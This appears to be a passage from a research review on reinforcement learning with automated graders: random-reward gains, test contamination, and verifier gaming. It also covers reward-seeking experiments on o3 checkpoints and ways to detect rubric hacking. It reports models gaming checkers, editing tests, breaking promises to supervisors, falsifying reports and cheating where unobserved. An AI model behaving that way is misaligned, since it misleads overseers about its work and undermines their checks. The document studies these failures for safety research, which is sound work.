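H(p) = −p log₂ p − (1 − p) log₂(1 − p)

A pass-or-fail verdict provides an average of 1 bit of information when half the responses pass, 0.54 bits when one in eight passes, and 0.011 bits when one in 1,000 passes. When success is rare, nearly every verdict is a rejection that the developers could have predicted.

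In the earlier example, a policy guesses an unknown birthday at random. Identifying the right day takes log₂ 365, or about 8.5, bits of information. One sentence of text can supply all of it, but a rejected guess rules out only one day and gives 0.004 bits. The policy needs 365 guesses on average to find the right day, so with 16 responses per question it would take about 23 passes through the training set. Real models don't guess evenly, and one that strongly favors a few wrong dates may never try the right one.

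Correctness verdicts also carry little information over a whole training run. Those on DeepSeek-R1-Zero's 5.3 million responses contained at most 5.3 million bits, or about 670 kilobytes, which is less than a typical phone photo.

This limits how much a policy can learn about the answers from the reward, but not how much its accuracy can improve. If a model has two methods, one right 60% of the time and the other 30%, a few dozen verdicts are usually enough to show which is better, and using that method everywhere improves the answers to thousands of questions. This kind of training is therefore good for choosing among things a model can already do, but poorly suited to teaching it facts.

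### What training on factual questions has changed

The experiments on factual questions described earlier mostly fit this argument. When Wei and colleagues trained a model with the usual right-or-wrong reward, its share of correct answers from memory on unfamiliar question sets rose by 4.6 points. But the model also stopped abstaining, and its accuracy on the questions it attempted fell from 37.7% to 36.7%. The whole gain could therefore have come from guessing on questions it used to decline rather than from better recall.

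With the three-level reward, the model answered a larger share of the questions it attempted correctly (60%), although its share of correct answers across all questions fell slightly. It had become better at choosing which questions to answer, including new ones, but there is no sign that it had learned new facts.

In Damani and colleagues' experiment, the right-or-wrong reward added 23.3 points on HotpotQA, the training task, but an average of only 0.6 on six other datasets. The model may have gained some of the 23.3 points by learning the wording of HotpotQA's answer key, since the grader used exact matching. Ren and colleagues' model got no more SimpleQA questions right after training than before.

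None of these experiments was designed to measure recall of facts outside the training set. A better experiment would separate facts the model sometimes recalls from those it never recalls, train on half of each group, and test on the other half. If the argument above is right, training could improve recall of the held-out facts in the first group but not in the second.

### Gains from random rewards

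A reward that ignores the response carries no information about the answers, so it should not teach a model anything. Shao and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B with GRPO on mathematics problems, replacing the correct reward with several worse ones, including one that ignored the response. The table shows the gains on MATH-500, where the model scored 49.4% before training.

| What earned the reward | Gain in points |
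|---|---|
| The correct answer | 29.1 |
| The most common of the model's own 64 earlier answers | 27.1 |
| A wrong answer that the model often gave | 24.1 |
| A coin flip | 21.4 |
| Any answer in the requested box | 13.8 |

(As described earlier, some of the "wrong" answers were in fact right.)

GRPO compares each response with the group average. With coin-flip rewards, if most of the rewarded responses are right, most of the penalised ones are too, so their effects on the model cancel on average. The coin-flip result therefore did not come from rewarding mostly correct answers.

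The gains were smaller on newer problems. On the 2024 AIME, random rewards added 10.2 points and correct rewards added 15.3. On the 2025 AIME, which is newer than the models, rewards that didn't use the correct answers changed scores by −0.4 to +4.5 points, and correct rewards had a clear advantage. Without informative rewards, scores for Llama models and the Allen Institute for AI's OLMo models mostly stayed flat or fell.

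Shao and colleagues traced much of the gain to the model's habit of writing Python. Before training, 65% of its responses contained Python, although it could not run the code and had to predict the output. Those responses were right 60.9% of the time, compared with 28.0% for the rest. Under random rewards, the share with code eventually reached 95.6%. Without any training, making the model begin every response with a sentence saying it would use Python raised the score by 15.0 points, about 70% of the gain from random rewards. The same opening cut a Llama model's score from 36.8% to 15.2%.

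They also rewarded Qwen2.5-Math-7B only for writing the word "python", and its score rose, whereas the same trigger had ruined the models in Egashira and colleagues' arithmetic experiments. This is probably because the word usually came with a good method in Qwen2.5-Math-7B and with invented output in the other models.

### Had the model memorised the test?

Wu, Zhang and colleagues (2025) proposed a simpler explanation in *Reasoning or Memorization?*: Qwen2.5-Math-7B had clearly seen much of MATH-500 in training. They gave the model the first 60% of each problem and asked it to continue. It reproduced the rest word for word for 54.6% of the problems and answered 53.6% of the problems correctly, without having seen the full question. The figures for a Llama model of similar size were 3.8% and 2.4%. On a test released in 2025, Qwen's figures fell to 0% and 2%.

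To test whether this mattered, they generated random arithmetic problems with five or ten steps, which no model could have seen. They trained on 700 problems of each length and tested on another 300. Only correct rewards gave steady improvement. Random rewards made training unstable, and rewarding wrong answers quickly ruined the model. With correct rewards, the model's usual score rose above the best of 16 attempts by the untrained model, which is some evidence that training did more than improve recall.

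However, the comparison changed more than the risk of memorisation. The answers were long decimals that the model could almost never match exactly, so the correct reward measured closeness on a scale from 0 to 1, while the random reward was still either 0 or 1. The problems may also have been too hard for random rewards to help, whether or not the model had seen them before.

Yan, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Spurious Rewards Paradox*, looked for evidence inside the model that it was recalling memorized answers. As training with incorrect rewards went on, Qwen2.5-Math-7B assigned higher probability to the correct MATH-500 answers but lower probability to the full text, including the questions. Llama and OLMo assigned lower probability to both. The researchers then copied the trained Qwen model's internal signals into the untrained one, layer by layer, and identified a few middle layers that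 seemed to trigger the stored answers. They could raise or lower the score on contaminated tests by strengthening or weakening certain units in those layers.

This is good evidence that recall contributes. But Yan and colleagues picked questions the model got wrong before training and right afterwards as their "leaked" examples. That group would also include questions the model had learned to solve or to format properly, so the experiment can't show how much of the gain was recall.

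### Clipping, strength and the starting score

Memory explains what the model might fall back on, but not why random rewards would push it there. Shao and colleagues attributed this to clipping, the GRPO rule that limits how far a token's probability can usefully move in one round. Wu and colleagues give an example with a limit of 20% of the starting probability. A token at 50% can rise to 60% or fall to 40%, so random pushes in the two directions balance. For a token at 85%, the upper limit would be 102%, which it can never reach. The rule therefore limits only decreases, so the probability drifts upward. In this way, random rewards could strengthen whatever the model already tends to do.

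Chen, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Exploration vs Exploitation*, argue that this effect is too weak to matter. Clipping affected at most 0.2% of tokens in their runs with Qwen2.5-Math-7B, and they calculate that the ordinary updates were at least 17 times larger than the correction from clipping. That ratio doesn't settle the question, because under random rewards the ordinary updates point in random directions and largely cancel, while a consistent bias adds up. A bias one seventeenth the size of the noise would outweigh the noise after about 290 (17²) independent samples, and each of their training steps used 2,048 responses.

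Their experiments are a more serious challenge. Random rewards often improved the score without clipping and sometimes lowered it with clipping. Shao and colleagues had found the reverse, though they also saw runs without clipping rise or fall by chance. Oertell, Zhan and colleagues trained the same model and saw GRPO improve it with one random seed and harm it with another. Algorithms without clipping or similar adjustments left the score flat. In a toy problem with two equally good choices, GRPO drifted toward the one that was more likely at the start. So the bias seems to exist, but a handful of runs can't show how much of the gain comes from it when results vary this much.

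Chen, Li and colleagues think that the model's strength matters more. Random rewards raised the MATH-500 score of a Llama model, previously trained on a stronger model's reasoning, from 65.6% to 76.6% within 100 steps, before an unclipped run broke down at about step 150. This shows that the effect isn't limited to Qwen, but it doesn't rule out memorisation, because they report that the models this one derives from also show contamination on MATH-500.

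Their theory measures how much useful guidance a model loses when random rewards replace correct ones. If n of G responses are right, the expected loss is n(G − n)/G. With 16 responses, the loss is 3 whether 12 or 4 are right, so greater accuracy reduces the loss only once more than half the responses are right. The smaller loss can explain why random rewards do a strong model little harm, but not why they would help it.

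Part of the gain may also come from a starting score that was measured too low. Chandak, Goel and Prabhu checked seven popular papers on reinforcement learning, including *Spurious Rewards*, against official or standardised results for the same models. In most of them, the reported score before training was much too low, and in several the trained model did worse than the untrained one did when tested properly. Wu and colleagues found that Qwen2.5-Math-7B scores far better without the chat template, the markers that divide a conversation into turns, so much of its apparent gain from training only brought it back to the score it gets without the template.

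### Random rewards on problems nobody had seen

The strongest evidence that memorisation can't explain everything came in September 2026. In *Probe with Participation Trophies*, Mao, Yu and colleagues (2026) generated new grade-school arithmetic problems and trained saved versions of OLMo-2 from different points in its original training. At the end of the main stage, when the model had read 3.9 trillion tokens, random rewards added an average of 4.3 points and correct rewards added 79.5. After another 5 billion tokens of more carefully chosen text, random rewards added an average of 26.8 points to a starting score of 13.5%. Four of the eight runs ended between 59.0% and 77.5%.

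This large gain was unusual. Across the 12 versions from that later stage, the average change under random rewards ranged from −11.8 to +26.8 points, and only three had an average gain above 10 points. A low starting score also makes a positive average more likely, because a model that starts at 13.5% can lose at most 13.5 points but can gain up to 86.5.

Mao and colleagues also trained two versions of the model on the same stored responses with the same random rewards. With one set of responses, the later version gained 13.7 points on average and the earlier one 2.9. The quality of the rewarded responses can't explain this difference, so Chen, Li and colleagues' account is at best incomplete.

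In one experiment, Mao and colleagues replaced every training question with random tokens. When the prompt kept the instruction to solve a mathematics problem, show the reasoning and put the answer on a marked line, the best of 32 runs rose from 20.5% to 68.5% on real problems. When the whole prompt was random tokens, the recorded scores stayed between 14.5% and 23%. The training contained no problems, so the policy can't have learned to solve any from it. It may have learned to follow the instruction more reliably, and so to use arithmetic skills it already had. Mao and colleagues acknowledge that the change could be this shallow.

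Mao and colleagues also prove that a random reward carries no information about which answers are correct. The proof covers training but not the choice of which run to report. Picking the best of 32 runs by test score uses the correct answers, so the averages across runs are a better guide to what random rewards do.

The researchers still disagree about how much of Qwen's 21.4-point gain came from memory, format and the switch to code, and about what role clipping played. All four could have contributed. In the February 2026 revision of their paper, Shao and colleagues still attribute the gain to clipping but add that such gains need not reflect a real improvement in ability. The dispute matters for other rewards too, because of the 46 studies in Gupta and Joshi's survey that trained a policy, 44 used a Qwen model. If a new reward raises Qwen2.5-Math-7B's score on MATH-500 by 20 points, that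 alone is very weak evidence that the model learned anything from the reward.

### Training on a single question

In 2025, Wang and colleagues published a method that trains a model on one question with its correct answer. When Shao and colleagues tried it on Qwen2.5-Math-7B, the MATH-500 score rose by 26.0 points, only 3.1 points less than the gain from the full training set. *Mirage or Method?* (2025) also lists this result among those that would be unexpected in other kinds of reinforcement learning.

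One answer can't contain the solutions to 500 other problems. Once the policy has found that answer, further rewards add no information about the truth set, although they can still favor some ways of reaching the answer over others. The gain must therefore come mostly from habits and skills the model already had. For comparison, the model gained 13.8 points from a reward for using the box and 21.4 from rewards assigned by coin flip.

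With few exceptions, the method did not improve models outside the Qwen family. According to *Mirage or Method?*, the surprising results depend on whether the model could already solve the task in some of several attempts. This fits the information argument, because a model that already has a good way to solve the task needs very little feedback to use it more often.

### Leaked answers

Test answers can accidentally leak into ordinary training text. Wu and colleagues point out that public code repositories contain many test problems with their official solutions, and that removing all of them from a huge collection of web pages is very difficult.

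Asking a model to complete a problem can reveal a leak, but the result should be compared with that of a model that can't have seen the problem. Given the first 80% of each 2025 AIME problem, a Llama model released in 2024 completed 3 of 30 word for word, so some endings are easy to guess. Qwen2.5-Math-7B completed 5 of the 30, which is too small a difference to mean much. On MATH-500, the difference was much larger, with Qwen completing 65.8% of the problems and Llama 17.8%.

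A leak of the training questions does a different kind of harm. If the policy remembers the recorded answer, it earns the reward whatever reasoning it writes, so training does little to favor good reasoning over bad. The match rate starts high and climbs quickly, which developers could easily mistake for fast learning.

A model that can search the web can look up a published answer key during the test without having memorised it. Using only new questions prevents this until someone posts the answers. If the model also has web access during training, the reward will strengthen the habit of looking for the key, which doesn't help with questions that nobody has answered yet.

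### Listing the trains instead of finding the rule

A policy can also produce the recorded answers without having seen them, if the question contains them. In *LLMs Gaming Verifiers*, Helff, Delfosse and colleagues (2026) studied puzzles that describe several trains and say which go east and which go west. The model has to find a general rule, such as "a train goes east if it has a red car". Many rules can be correct, so the grader applies the model's rule to the trains in the puzzle and checks the directions, rather than comparing the rule with a stored one.

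Some models instead listed each train's direction (train 0 goes east, train 1 goes east, and so on). The list gets every direction right, so the grader accepts it, but it can't be used to predict the direction of any other train. In some cases the models wrote the list as a rule, such as "a train goes east if it has car 0_1 or car 10_1", where each car belongs to only one train.

To detect this, Helff and colleagues renamed every train and car, kept colours and other features the same, and checked the same answer again. A rule about red cars still passes the second check, but a list of the old names fails. The table shows the results for the 250 hardest puzzles. The first column combines the answers that passed both checks with those that passed only before renaming.

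| Model | Passed the original check | Also passed after renaming |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 nano | 77% | 3% |
| GPT-5 mini, high effort | 68% | 44% |
| GPT-5 | 50% | 50% |
| GPT-4.5 | 2% | 2% |

The smallest GPT-5 model looks much better than the largest on the original check, but it solves almost nothing after renaming. More reasoning also led GPT-5 mini to give more lists. Over all 1,000 puzzles, it gave none at low effort, 32 at medium effort and more than 80 at high effort.

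Helff and colleagues attribute the lists to RLVR because the models they believe were trained without it never produced any. That comparison is suggestive at best, since they had to guess how OpenAI trained its models, and two OLMo models known to have been trained with RLVR also produced no lists. A version of the larger OLMo model with more RLVR training produced 13 lists, which fits their explanation better.

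Their training experiment is more convincing. They trained two copies of a 7-billion-parameter OLMo model for about 500 steps, rewarding one with the original check and the other with the renamed version. In the first run, the two scores rose together until about step 250. The score on the original check then kept rising while the score after renaming levelled off, and by the end the gap was about 3.5 points out of 10. In the second run, the gap stayed near zero.

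The renamed check stops lists of names, but it may not stop every kind of list. A policy could describe each eastbound train by a combination of features that no westbound train in the puzzle has, and join the descriptions with "or". This answer would pass the renamed check but fail on new trains, so testing the rule on trains outside the puzzle would catch it.

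## Whether the model comes to aim at the grader's approval

A policy can learn to list the trains without representing the checker at all, because the update strengthens whatever passed. But a language model's training text includes a great deal about tests and how people mark them, so the model could learn to predict what the grader would accept and write that. As long as the record is right, such a model is just as accurate as one that gives its best estimate of the truth. The two differ when the record is wrong or when there is no record to check against.

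### Two ways to fit the same labels

*Eliciting latent knowledge* (Christiano, Cotra and Xu, 2021) illustrates the problem with the example of an imaginary vault that holds a diamond. An AI system runs the vault's defences and predicts what the security camera will show. Its plans are too complicated for people to follow, so people judge them by the predicted video. A plan that swaps the diamond for a convincing fake would look fine to them in that video.

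The prediction system must have represented the swap somehow, or it could not have predicted the video. So the owners train an extra part of the network, the reporter, to answer questions such as whether the diamond is still there. They train it on cases simple enough for people to label with confidence.

Two different reporters fit those labels. A "direct translator" translates the system's own model of events into human terms. A "human simulator" predicts what a person watching the video would conclude. Both give the same answers on the simple cases, so they have the same training loss. When the diamond has been replaced with a convincing fake, the translator answers that the real one is gone and the simulator answers that it is still there.

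When answers are graded against an answer key, the equivalent of the human simulator is a policy that predicts the recorded answer. It might do this using information from its training text about quiz-writers, popular beliefs and the usual sources of such questions.

### A question with a false recorded answer

Suppose a question asks which metal conducts electricity best at room temperature. The answer is silver, but the annotator believed it was copper and recorded "copper" in the answer key. The policy has seen both the correct fact and the common mistake in its training text. It answers silver in six of its eight responses and copper in two. Under GRPO, each copper response gets an advantage of +1.73 and each silver response gets −0.58.

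Suppose the key has 1,000 questions, ten of them with false entries of this kind, and the policy knows all the true answers. On the other 990 questions, reporting the truth and predicting the key produce the same answer and earn the same reward of 1, so the policy learns nothing about which approach to use. The rewards differ only on the ten false entries, and there they always favour predicting the key. Training on a key that is 99% right can therefore still teach the policy to predict the key instead of reporting the truth.

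A policy gains from predicting the answer key instead of the truth only if it can predict the key's errors. Random typing mistakes give it no advantage, because nothing in the question points to them. Even the copper entry might teach the policy only a false claim about copper. For the worse outcome, the policy would have to generalise from a handful of such questions to a habit of predicting what the annotator would have written.

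Christiano and colleagues mostly set label errors aside. They think developers could plausibly eliminate errors from the training set, but they consider the problem hard even then, because perfect labels do not favour the translator.

### Why more labels may not settle it

Adding more questions that people can label confidently only adds cases on which the two reporters agree. Better labels help up to a point. In one proposal, a person secretly tampers with the vault's camera and then labels the resulting video, which would fool anyone else. A reporter that imitates an ordinary observer gets some of these answers wrong, but one that imitates an observer who checks for every trick a person could devise still gets them all right.

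Developers could also give the labellers AI assistants that explain unfamiliar tricks, and the reporter could then imitate the assisted labellers. Each improvement makes the imitating reporter more accurate, but it can still fail on anything the labelling process cannot detect. Hiring physicists would remove the copper error from an answer key but leave the mistakes that physicists share.

The argument shows only that this failure is plausible. Christiano and colleagues reject a training method if they can describe one plausible case in which it fails, and they don't estimate how likely that case is. They also grant that honest translation might be the most natural thing for a network to learn, since the network has already built up an understanding of the situation. This point seems fairly strong for short factual questions, because recalling "silver" takes fewer steps than recalling it,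 modelling an annotator and changing the answer to "copper".

Some truth sets also avoid the problem because their answers don't come from anyone's opinion. A program that multiplies two large numbers records the right product whatever people would have guessed, so predicting the recorded answer is the same task as finding the truth. Christiano and colleagues agree that labels which go beyond human judgement would favour the translator over a simple human simulator. But such labels exist mostly for subjects where the truth was already easy to check. A policy could work out the true answers in arithmetic and still predict the annotator's answers to history questions.

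Another reply is to look for the model's knowledge inside the network rather than in its answers. *Eliciting Latent Knowledge from Quirky Language Models* fine-tuned models to make systematic errors whenever the prompt contained the name "Bob". Linear probes, simple classifiers that read a network's internal signals, usually recovered the right answer anyway, especially from the middle layers. So a model that has learned to write "copper" may still represent "silver" internally. But researchers train these probes on labelled examples too, so the original ambiguity also applies to them. On questions that nobody can label, a probe could be tracking what a labeller would believe rather than what is true.

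### Changing what a model believes about its grader

If a model is trying to satisfy its grader, its behaviour should change when its beliefs about the grader change. Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues used this idea to test OpenAI models in *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (2026). They call a model reward-seeking to the degree that it represents its grader and acts on beliefs about what the grader rewards. Reward hacking refers only to behaviour, so a model that always skips difficult software tests is reward hacking even if it does so out of habit.

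To test whether models aim at the grader's approval, Højmark and colleagues fine-tuned them on thousands of invented memos, news articles and academic papers that presented the grader's preference as an established fact. The documents described what the grader rewards but never how AI models behave, so a model could not simply copy behaviour it had read about. The more obvious method is to state the preference in the prompt, but models sometimes recognised this as a test. One reasoned that it should side with users because graders would reward that, which made its choice useless as evidence.

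The researchers' first version still failed because it taught a model the preference of one party at a time, and the model assumed that other parties agreed. For example, a model trained to please OpenAI's leadership read that EU law required a certain coding style, and concluded that the leadership must want it too. The researchers therefore taught the model that two parties had conflicting preferences. One copy of the model learns that the grader prefers double quotation marks in code and users prefer single ones, and a second copy learns the reverse. If the first copy uses double quotation marks much more often than the second, the model is following the grader.

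To check the method, they trained versions of gpt-oss-120b, an open OpenAI model, each to please a known party. The method identified the right party in most comparisons, but the version trained to please users slightly favoured the grader in three of four sets of tasks. The original model already favoured the grader, and the training had probably not fully reversed that preference.

They then tested four checkpoints from a capabilities-focused reinforcement learning run for OpenAI's o3 that included no safety training. For each checkpoint they fine-tuned 36 copies, covering three coding styles and every pairing of the grader, users, OpenAI's leadership and EU law. Over 14 coding tests, the average preference for the grader's style rose from the early to the late checkpoints in all three pairings that included the grader. Preferences in the other pairings changed much less, which counts against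 the explanation that later checkpoints simply absorbed the documents better, since that should have widened those gaps too. The rise was clear on short Python problems but smaller and less certain on some of the longer tasks.

Coding style is harmless, so they also tested honesty. In one task, the model has to promise a supervisor not to use a certain editing tool, and then can't finish the job without it. In the documents, the grader rewards completed tasks but the leadership wants honesty. The table gives the share of runs in which the model broke its promise.

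| Checkpoint | Grader rewards completion, leadership wants honesty | Grader rewards honesty, leadership wants completion |
|---|---|---|
| Early | 40% | 24% |
| Late | 87% | 9% |

The early checkpoint's odds of breaking the promise were about twice as high in the first condition, and the late checkpoint's were about 68 times as high. The late checkpoint already broke the promise at close to the 87% rate before it read any documents. So learning that OpenAI's leadership demanded honesty barely affected it, while learning that the grader rewarded honesty nearly stopped it from breaking the promise. The results were similar in a second task, where the model could falsify a regulatory report.

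This is the best evidence so far that reinforcement learning can make a model more responsive to its grader than to its developers, but it comes from one training run and mostly from short tasks. The researchers also didn't compare the fine-tuned copies with the originals on a broad range of unrelated prompts, so the fine-tuning might have changed the models in ways they missed.

### A replication that found nothing

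In December 2026 a pseudonymous researcher tried the method on the open model Olmo 3 and did not find the effect (vigji, 2026, *Does RLVR make Olmo a reward seeker?*). Olmo's developers have published versions from before and after RLVR, so outsiders can make the comparison that only OpenAI and its partners could make for o3.

The set-ups differ in several ways that could matter. The o3 checkpoints came from a leading laboratory's commercial training run, which probably involved far more reinforcement learning than Olmo received. Højmark and colleagues updated all of o3's weights when they taught it the new beliefs, while vigji trained adapters, which are small add-ons to the network. Adapters alone probably don't explain the different results, because Højmark and colleagues also used them on gpt-oss-120b and found large effects.

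When this method finds no reward-seeking, the result is also hard to interpret. Højmark and colleagues had to revise their documents and training recipe many times before they got reliable results. They warn that on a new model, a null result could mean either that the model isn't reward-seeking or that the documents didn't work. Models could often repeat an implanted fact when asked directly but still fail to use it in a task. A null result would be more convincing if the same documents had a clear effect on a copy of Olmo deliberately trained to please its grader.

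RLVR does seem to have changed a related trait in Olmo, which is how often it mentions that it might be in a test. *Tracing eval awareness emergence through training of Olmo 3* compares two 32-billion-parameter versions that differ only in about three extra weeks of RLVR. The later version mentioned this about twice as often. RLVR was not the only cause, because an earlier stage of training on example responses had also raised the rate substantially, before training on preferences lowered it again. A model can also notice that it is being tested without trying to please the grader.

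The replication is therefore a good reason not to assume that every RLVR run produces reward-seeking, but it provides little evidence about o3. The two results are compatible if the effect appears only with a more capable model or a longer and more varied run.

### Why variety might favour reward-seeking

Variety in the environments (types of task, each with its own grader) could matter because a trick that fools one grader usually fails on others, while working out what each grader rewards helps in every environment. Suppose a training run has 100,000 responses. In each environment, 1% of the policy's responses use a trick that works only there, and 0.1% reason about what the grader is checking. Both strategies always earn the reward in this example.

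With one environment, the trick earns 1,000 rewards and the reasoning earns 100. With 100 environments and the same total number of responses, each local trick earns only ten, while the reasoning still earns 100. The two totals are equal at ten environments, and would be equal at 100 if the reasoning had started out ten times rarer.

*Physics of RL* proposes that more varied training makes reward-seeking more likely to emerge, and finds this pattern in a toy model. In that model, however rare reward-seeking is at the start, enough variety lets it dominate by the end. When initial frequency is plotted against variety on logarithmic scales, the boundary of the region where reward-seeking dominates is roughly a straight line. Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (2026), written with researchers from OpenAI, Anthropic and Redwood Research, makes such arguments more formal with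 a framework for quantifying the training pressures that make a trait more or less common. Researchers could use such measurements to test whether variety favours reward-seeking.

However, doing the task properly also works across environments, so variety favours it too where graders are sound, and it is presumably far more common at the start of training. Reward-seeking has an advantage only where the graders' errors are frequent and easy to anticipate. For truth matching, this suggests that mixing several answer keys would help if each had its own unpredictable mistakes, because truth would be the only thing they had in common. It would help much less if all the keys contained the same popular misconceptions, or if the policy could predict from a question's style which key it came from.

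### Whether cheating spreads

A policy that learns to cheat on one kind of task might learn only that trick, or it might become more inclined to cheat in general. Højmark and colleagues tested two models that Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, had trained on programming tasks until they passed by editing the test files. This training raised gpt-oss-120b's average shift towards the grader's preferred coding style from 33 to 86 percentage points, but raised Kimi K2.5's only from 2 to 15. The documents never mentioned editing tests, so gpt-oss-120b, at least, had learned something broader than that one trick.

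Other experiments looked for worse behaviour. *(Some) Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Non-Production RL* trained open models in settings where they could learn to hack the reward, and measured their conduct on separate tests throughout training. Some models learned about the hacks from the prompt and others from synthetic documents. Hacking led to more misconduct in some set-ups than in others. The prompted models produced the more extreme examples, but some of those trained on documents misbehaved more often overall. One of the worst was a 7-billion-parameter Olmo model, which suggests that the effect does not require a frontier model.

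Cheating will not necessarily keep increasing. Højmark and colleagues cite a June 2026 evaluation in which the independent evaluator METR detected a higher cheating rate in OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol than it had in any other public model, at least in one standard set-up. By December, *A model that cheats on low-stakes tasks points to larger problems* (Cawley, 2026) had described a report that the newest models from OpenAI and Anthropic are far less likely to cheat on complex tasks.

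Users benefit when the models cheat less, but a drop in cheating doesn't show what caused it. If developers improve their graders so that cheating no longer raises the grade, a model that aims to do the task and a model that aims only for a high grade will both stop cheating. The second may start again wherever it predicts that nobody is checking.

### A habit need not become a goal

A model can reliably earn high rewards without representing reward at all, which is a serious objection to saying that it aims at the grader's approval. Reward is a number that the training program uses to adjust the network, and in ordinary RLVR the policy never receives it as input. The update strengthens whatever computation came before a high reward, whether or not that computation represents reward. Højmark and colleagues accept this point, which they credit to a 2022 argument by Turner.

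Most of the failures described so far fit this account. The policy in the arithmetic experiments could learn to write "python" without understanding how its checker worked. *2025 era reward hacking does not show that reward is the optimization target* argues similarly that hacks by more recent and more sophisticated models are not evidence that reward has become their goal.

But the same mechanism can strengthen thoughts about graders. If a model writes "the tests probably check only the last line" and then gets a high reward, the update makes such reasoning more likely. This reasoning was already common in o3. On tests designed to bring it out, the two checkpoints mentioned the grader in 30–32% of transcripts. Højmark and colleagues also report Anthropic's finding that suppressing Claude Fable 5's internal representation of the grader during training tasks changed the model's behaviour and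 lowered its reward. Such interventions can disrupt other things too, but the result suggests that the representation helped the model earn reward.

One commenter on the essay about 2025-era hacking doubts that o3 would seize control of its own reward signal if it could, and thinks it "wants" to solve the task only in certain coding contexts, but expects that reinforcement learning could make more capable models care, at least partly, about something close to reward. Redwood Research's *Fitness-Seekers* argues that the motive usually assumed, wanting a high reward on the current task, is only one of several similar motives, and that the others are at least as plausible and carry different risks. For instance, a model that sought approval only to avoid being modified would look the same in training as one that wanted reward, but it would have no reason to keep pleasing a grader that could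 no longer affect it.

Fixed habits alone don't easily explain the evidence from o3, because the model's training rewards were the same in both conditions and only its beliefs differed. But the evidence doesn't show that approval is the model's overriding goal, since a learned habit of checking what the grader will reward, active mainly on coding tasks, would produce the same results.

### What would separate them on factual questions

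The same design could work for an answer key. Researchers would teach one copy of a trained model that a quiz's answer key lists "copper" for a question, and teach another copy that it lists "silver". They would then ask both copies that question as part of the quiz.

| What training produced | Answer if the key says copper | Answer if the key says silver |
|---|---|---|
| A model that reports what it knows | Silver | Silver |
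| A false belief, or a fixed habit of answering copper | Copper | Copper |
| A model that predicts the key | Copper | Silver |

The documents would also have to state in both cases that physicists have measured silver as the better conductor. Otherwise an honest model might treat the key as evidence about which metal conducts better and change its answer. The model that read about EU law changed its answer about what OpenAI's leadership wanted in a similar way. Running the test on checkpoints from before, during and after RLVR would show whether training had caused the difference.

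None of the reward-seeking experiments above used factual questions, and there are reasons to expect a weaker effect with them. Programming tasks often include visible tests, and a model can sometimes open the grading script. In the train puzzles from Helff and colleagues, the prompt included the trains that the checker would use. But a policy answering a question about a birth date can't see the key, and its best guess at the recorded answer is usually the true answer, so thinking about the grader brings little extra reward. Højmark and colleagues limit their claims to the kinds of task they tested, and even among coding tasks the rise was uneven.

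The risk is higher when a model can tell from the question whose opinion will count. If the question is about a disputed border, a drug's side effects or the cause of a war, it may be fairly clear which source the key follows. A model that had learned to predict the key would then give that source's view, even when it had good evidence that the source was wrong. A general-purpose model may also bring this habit from other tasks, since developers usually train the same network on code, mathematics and factual questions. The belief-swapping test could directly measure whether a habit learned from software tests carries over to questions about history.

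## Detecting the gap and narrowing it

The reward curve looks much the same whether a policy is getting better at the task or gaming its grader, so developers need a second measurement to tell the two apart. They can have the policy answer a fixed set of questions at regular intervals and grade each answer with both the training grader and an oracle. The gains are probably real if both scores rise, but if only the training grader's score rises, the policy is learning to game the grader.

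### Two grades for every answer

Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, did this for long answers to medical and science questions. Each question had a rubric, a weighted list of criteria for a good answer, as its truth set. A language model, the matcher, decided which criteria an answer met, and the reward was the weighted share of criteria it accepted. They trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct once with a weak matcher, GPT-4o-mini, and once with a stronger one, GPT-OSS-120B. Every 25 steps, a panel of three models from different developers (GPT-5.4, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6) applied the same rubrics to Qwen's answers to 300 test questions.

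At each check, the researchers took the criteria that the matcher had begun to accept since the previous check and measured what share all three judges rejected. With the weak matcher, this share rose from 39% to 65% in medicine and from 63% to 75% in science. With the strong matcher, it stayed between 15% and 28%, with no upward trend. A share above half means that most of the newest gains in reward are errors, but not that most of the total reward was undeserved. The share can also rise because the policy runs out of real improvements, even if the matcher errs no more often than before.

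On HealthBench, a separate test with criteria written by doctors, the policy from the weak medical run peaked at step 200 and had lost a quarter of its gain by step 450. The reward didn't show this drop, because it kept rising almost to the end of training.

The matcher often marked a criterion with two requirements as met when the answer satisfied only one. It also gave credit for claims the answer never stated, and for points that were on topic but weren't the required ones. GPT-4o-mini made about seven times as many of these errors as GPT-OSS-120B, though the mix of error types was nearly the same. Developers could probably prevent some of these errors without a better model by splitting compound criteria into separate ones.

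Running a panel of three leading models on every criterion is expensive, so Mahmoud and colleagues also tested a signal that needs no judge. They sampled ten answers to each question with the rubric in the policy's prompt, then compared the probabilities the policy gave those answers with and without the rubric. A small difference means the policy already writes much as it would with the rubric in its prompt. In every run, this measure peaked within 100 steps of the peak in the panel's score. Developers could use it to decide when to stop training, though the evidence comes from a few runs with one random seed each.

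### When the rubric is at fault

The panel used the same rubrics as the matcher, so it could catch the matcher's mistakes but not faults in the rubrics. To find those faults, Mahmoud and colleagues had the judges compare the model's answers from before and after the medical training run that used the strong matcher. The judges preferred the trained model on 85.8% of questions when they had the rubric, but preferred the untrained model on 78.4% when they didn't. On seven-point scales, the trained model gained 1.07 points for completeness but lost 0.85 for factual correctness and 2.91 for conciseness.

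The likely reason is that about 90% of the rubrics' weight was for things an answer should contain, and less than 9% was for avoiding errors and other faults. The policy learned to write longer answers with more claims, including more wrong ones. Relevance terms or an all-or-nothing penalty for contradictions might fix this, but a better matcher can't.

In general, an oracle can reveal errors only in the parts of the grader that it doesn't share. If the answer key wrongly lists copper as the best conductor, an oracle that uses the same key will also mark "copper" as right.

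### When the oracle is wrong too

Judges from different developers can make the same mistakes. Gupta and Joshi report that nine leading judges together gave about as much information as two independent ones. If every pair of judges is equally correlated, the standard formula implies that a panel of three is worth about 1.6 independent judges.

A policy may also learn to write answers that persuade judges in general. Gupta and Joshi describe training runs in which the training judge reasoned before giving its verdict. The policy's answers also fooled the separate, more trusted judge, winning 89.6% of comparisons on a creative-writing test. Both scores then rise and the plot doesn't show the problem, so people should still read a sample of the answers.

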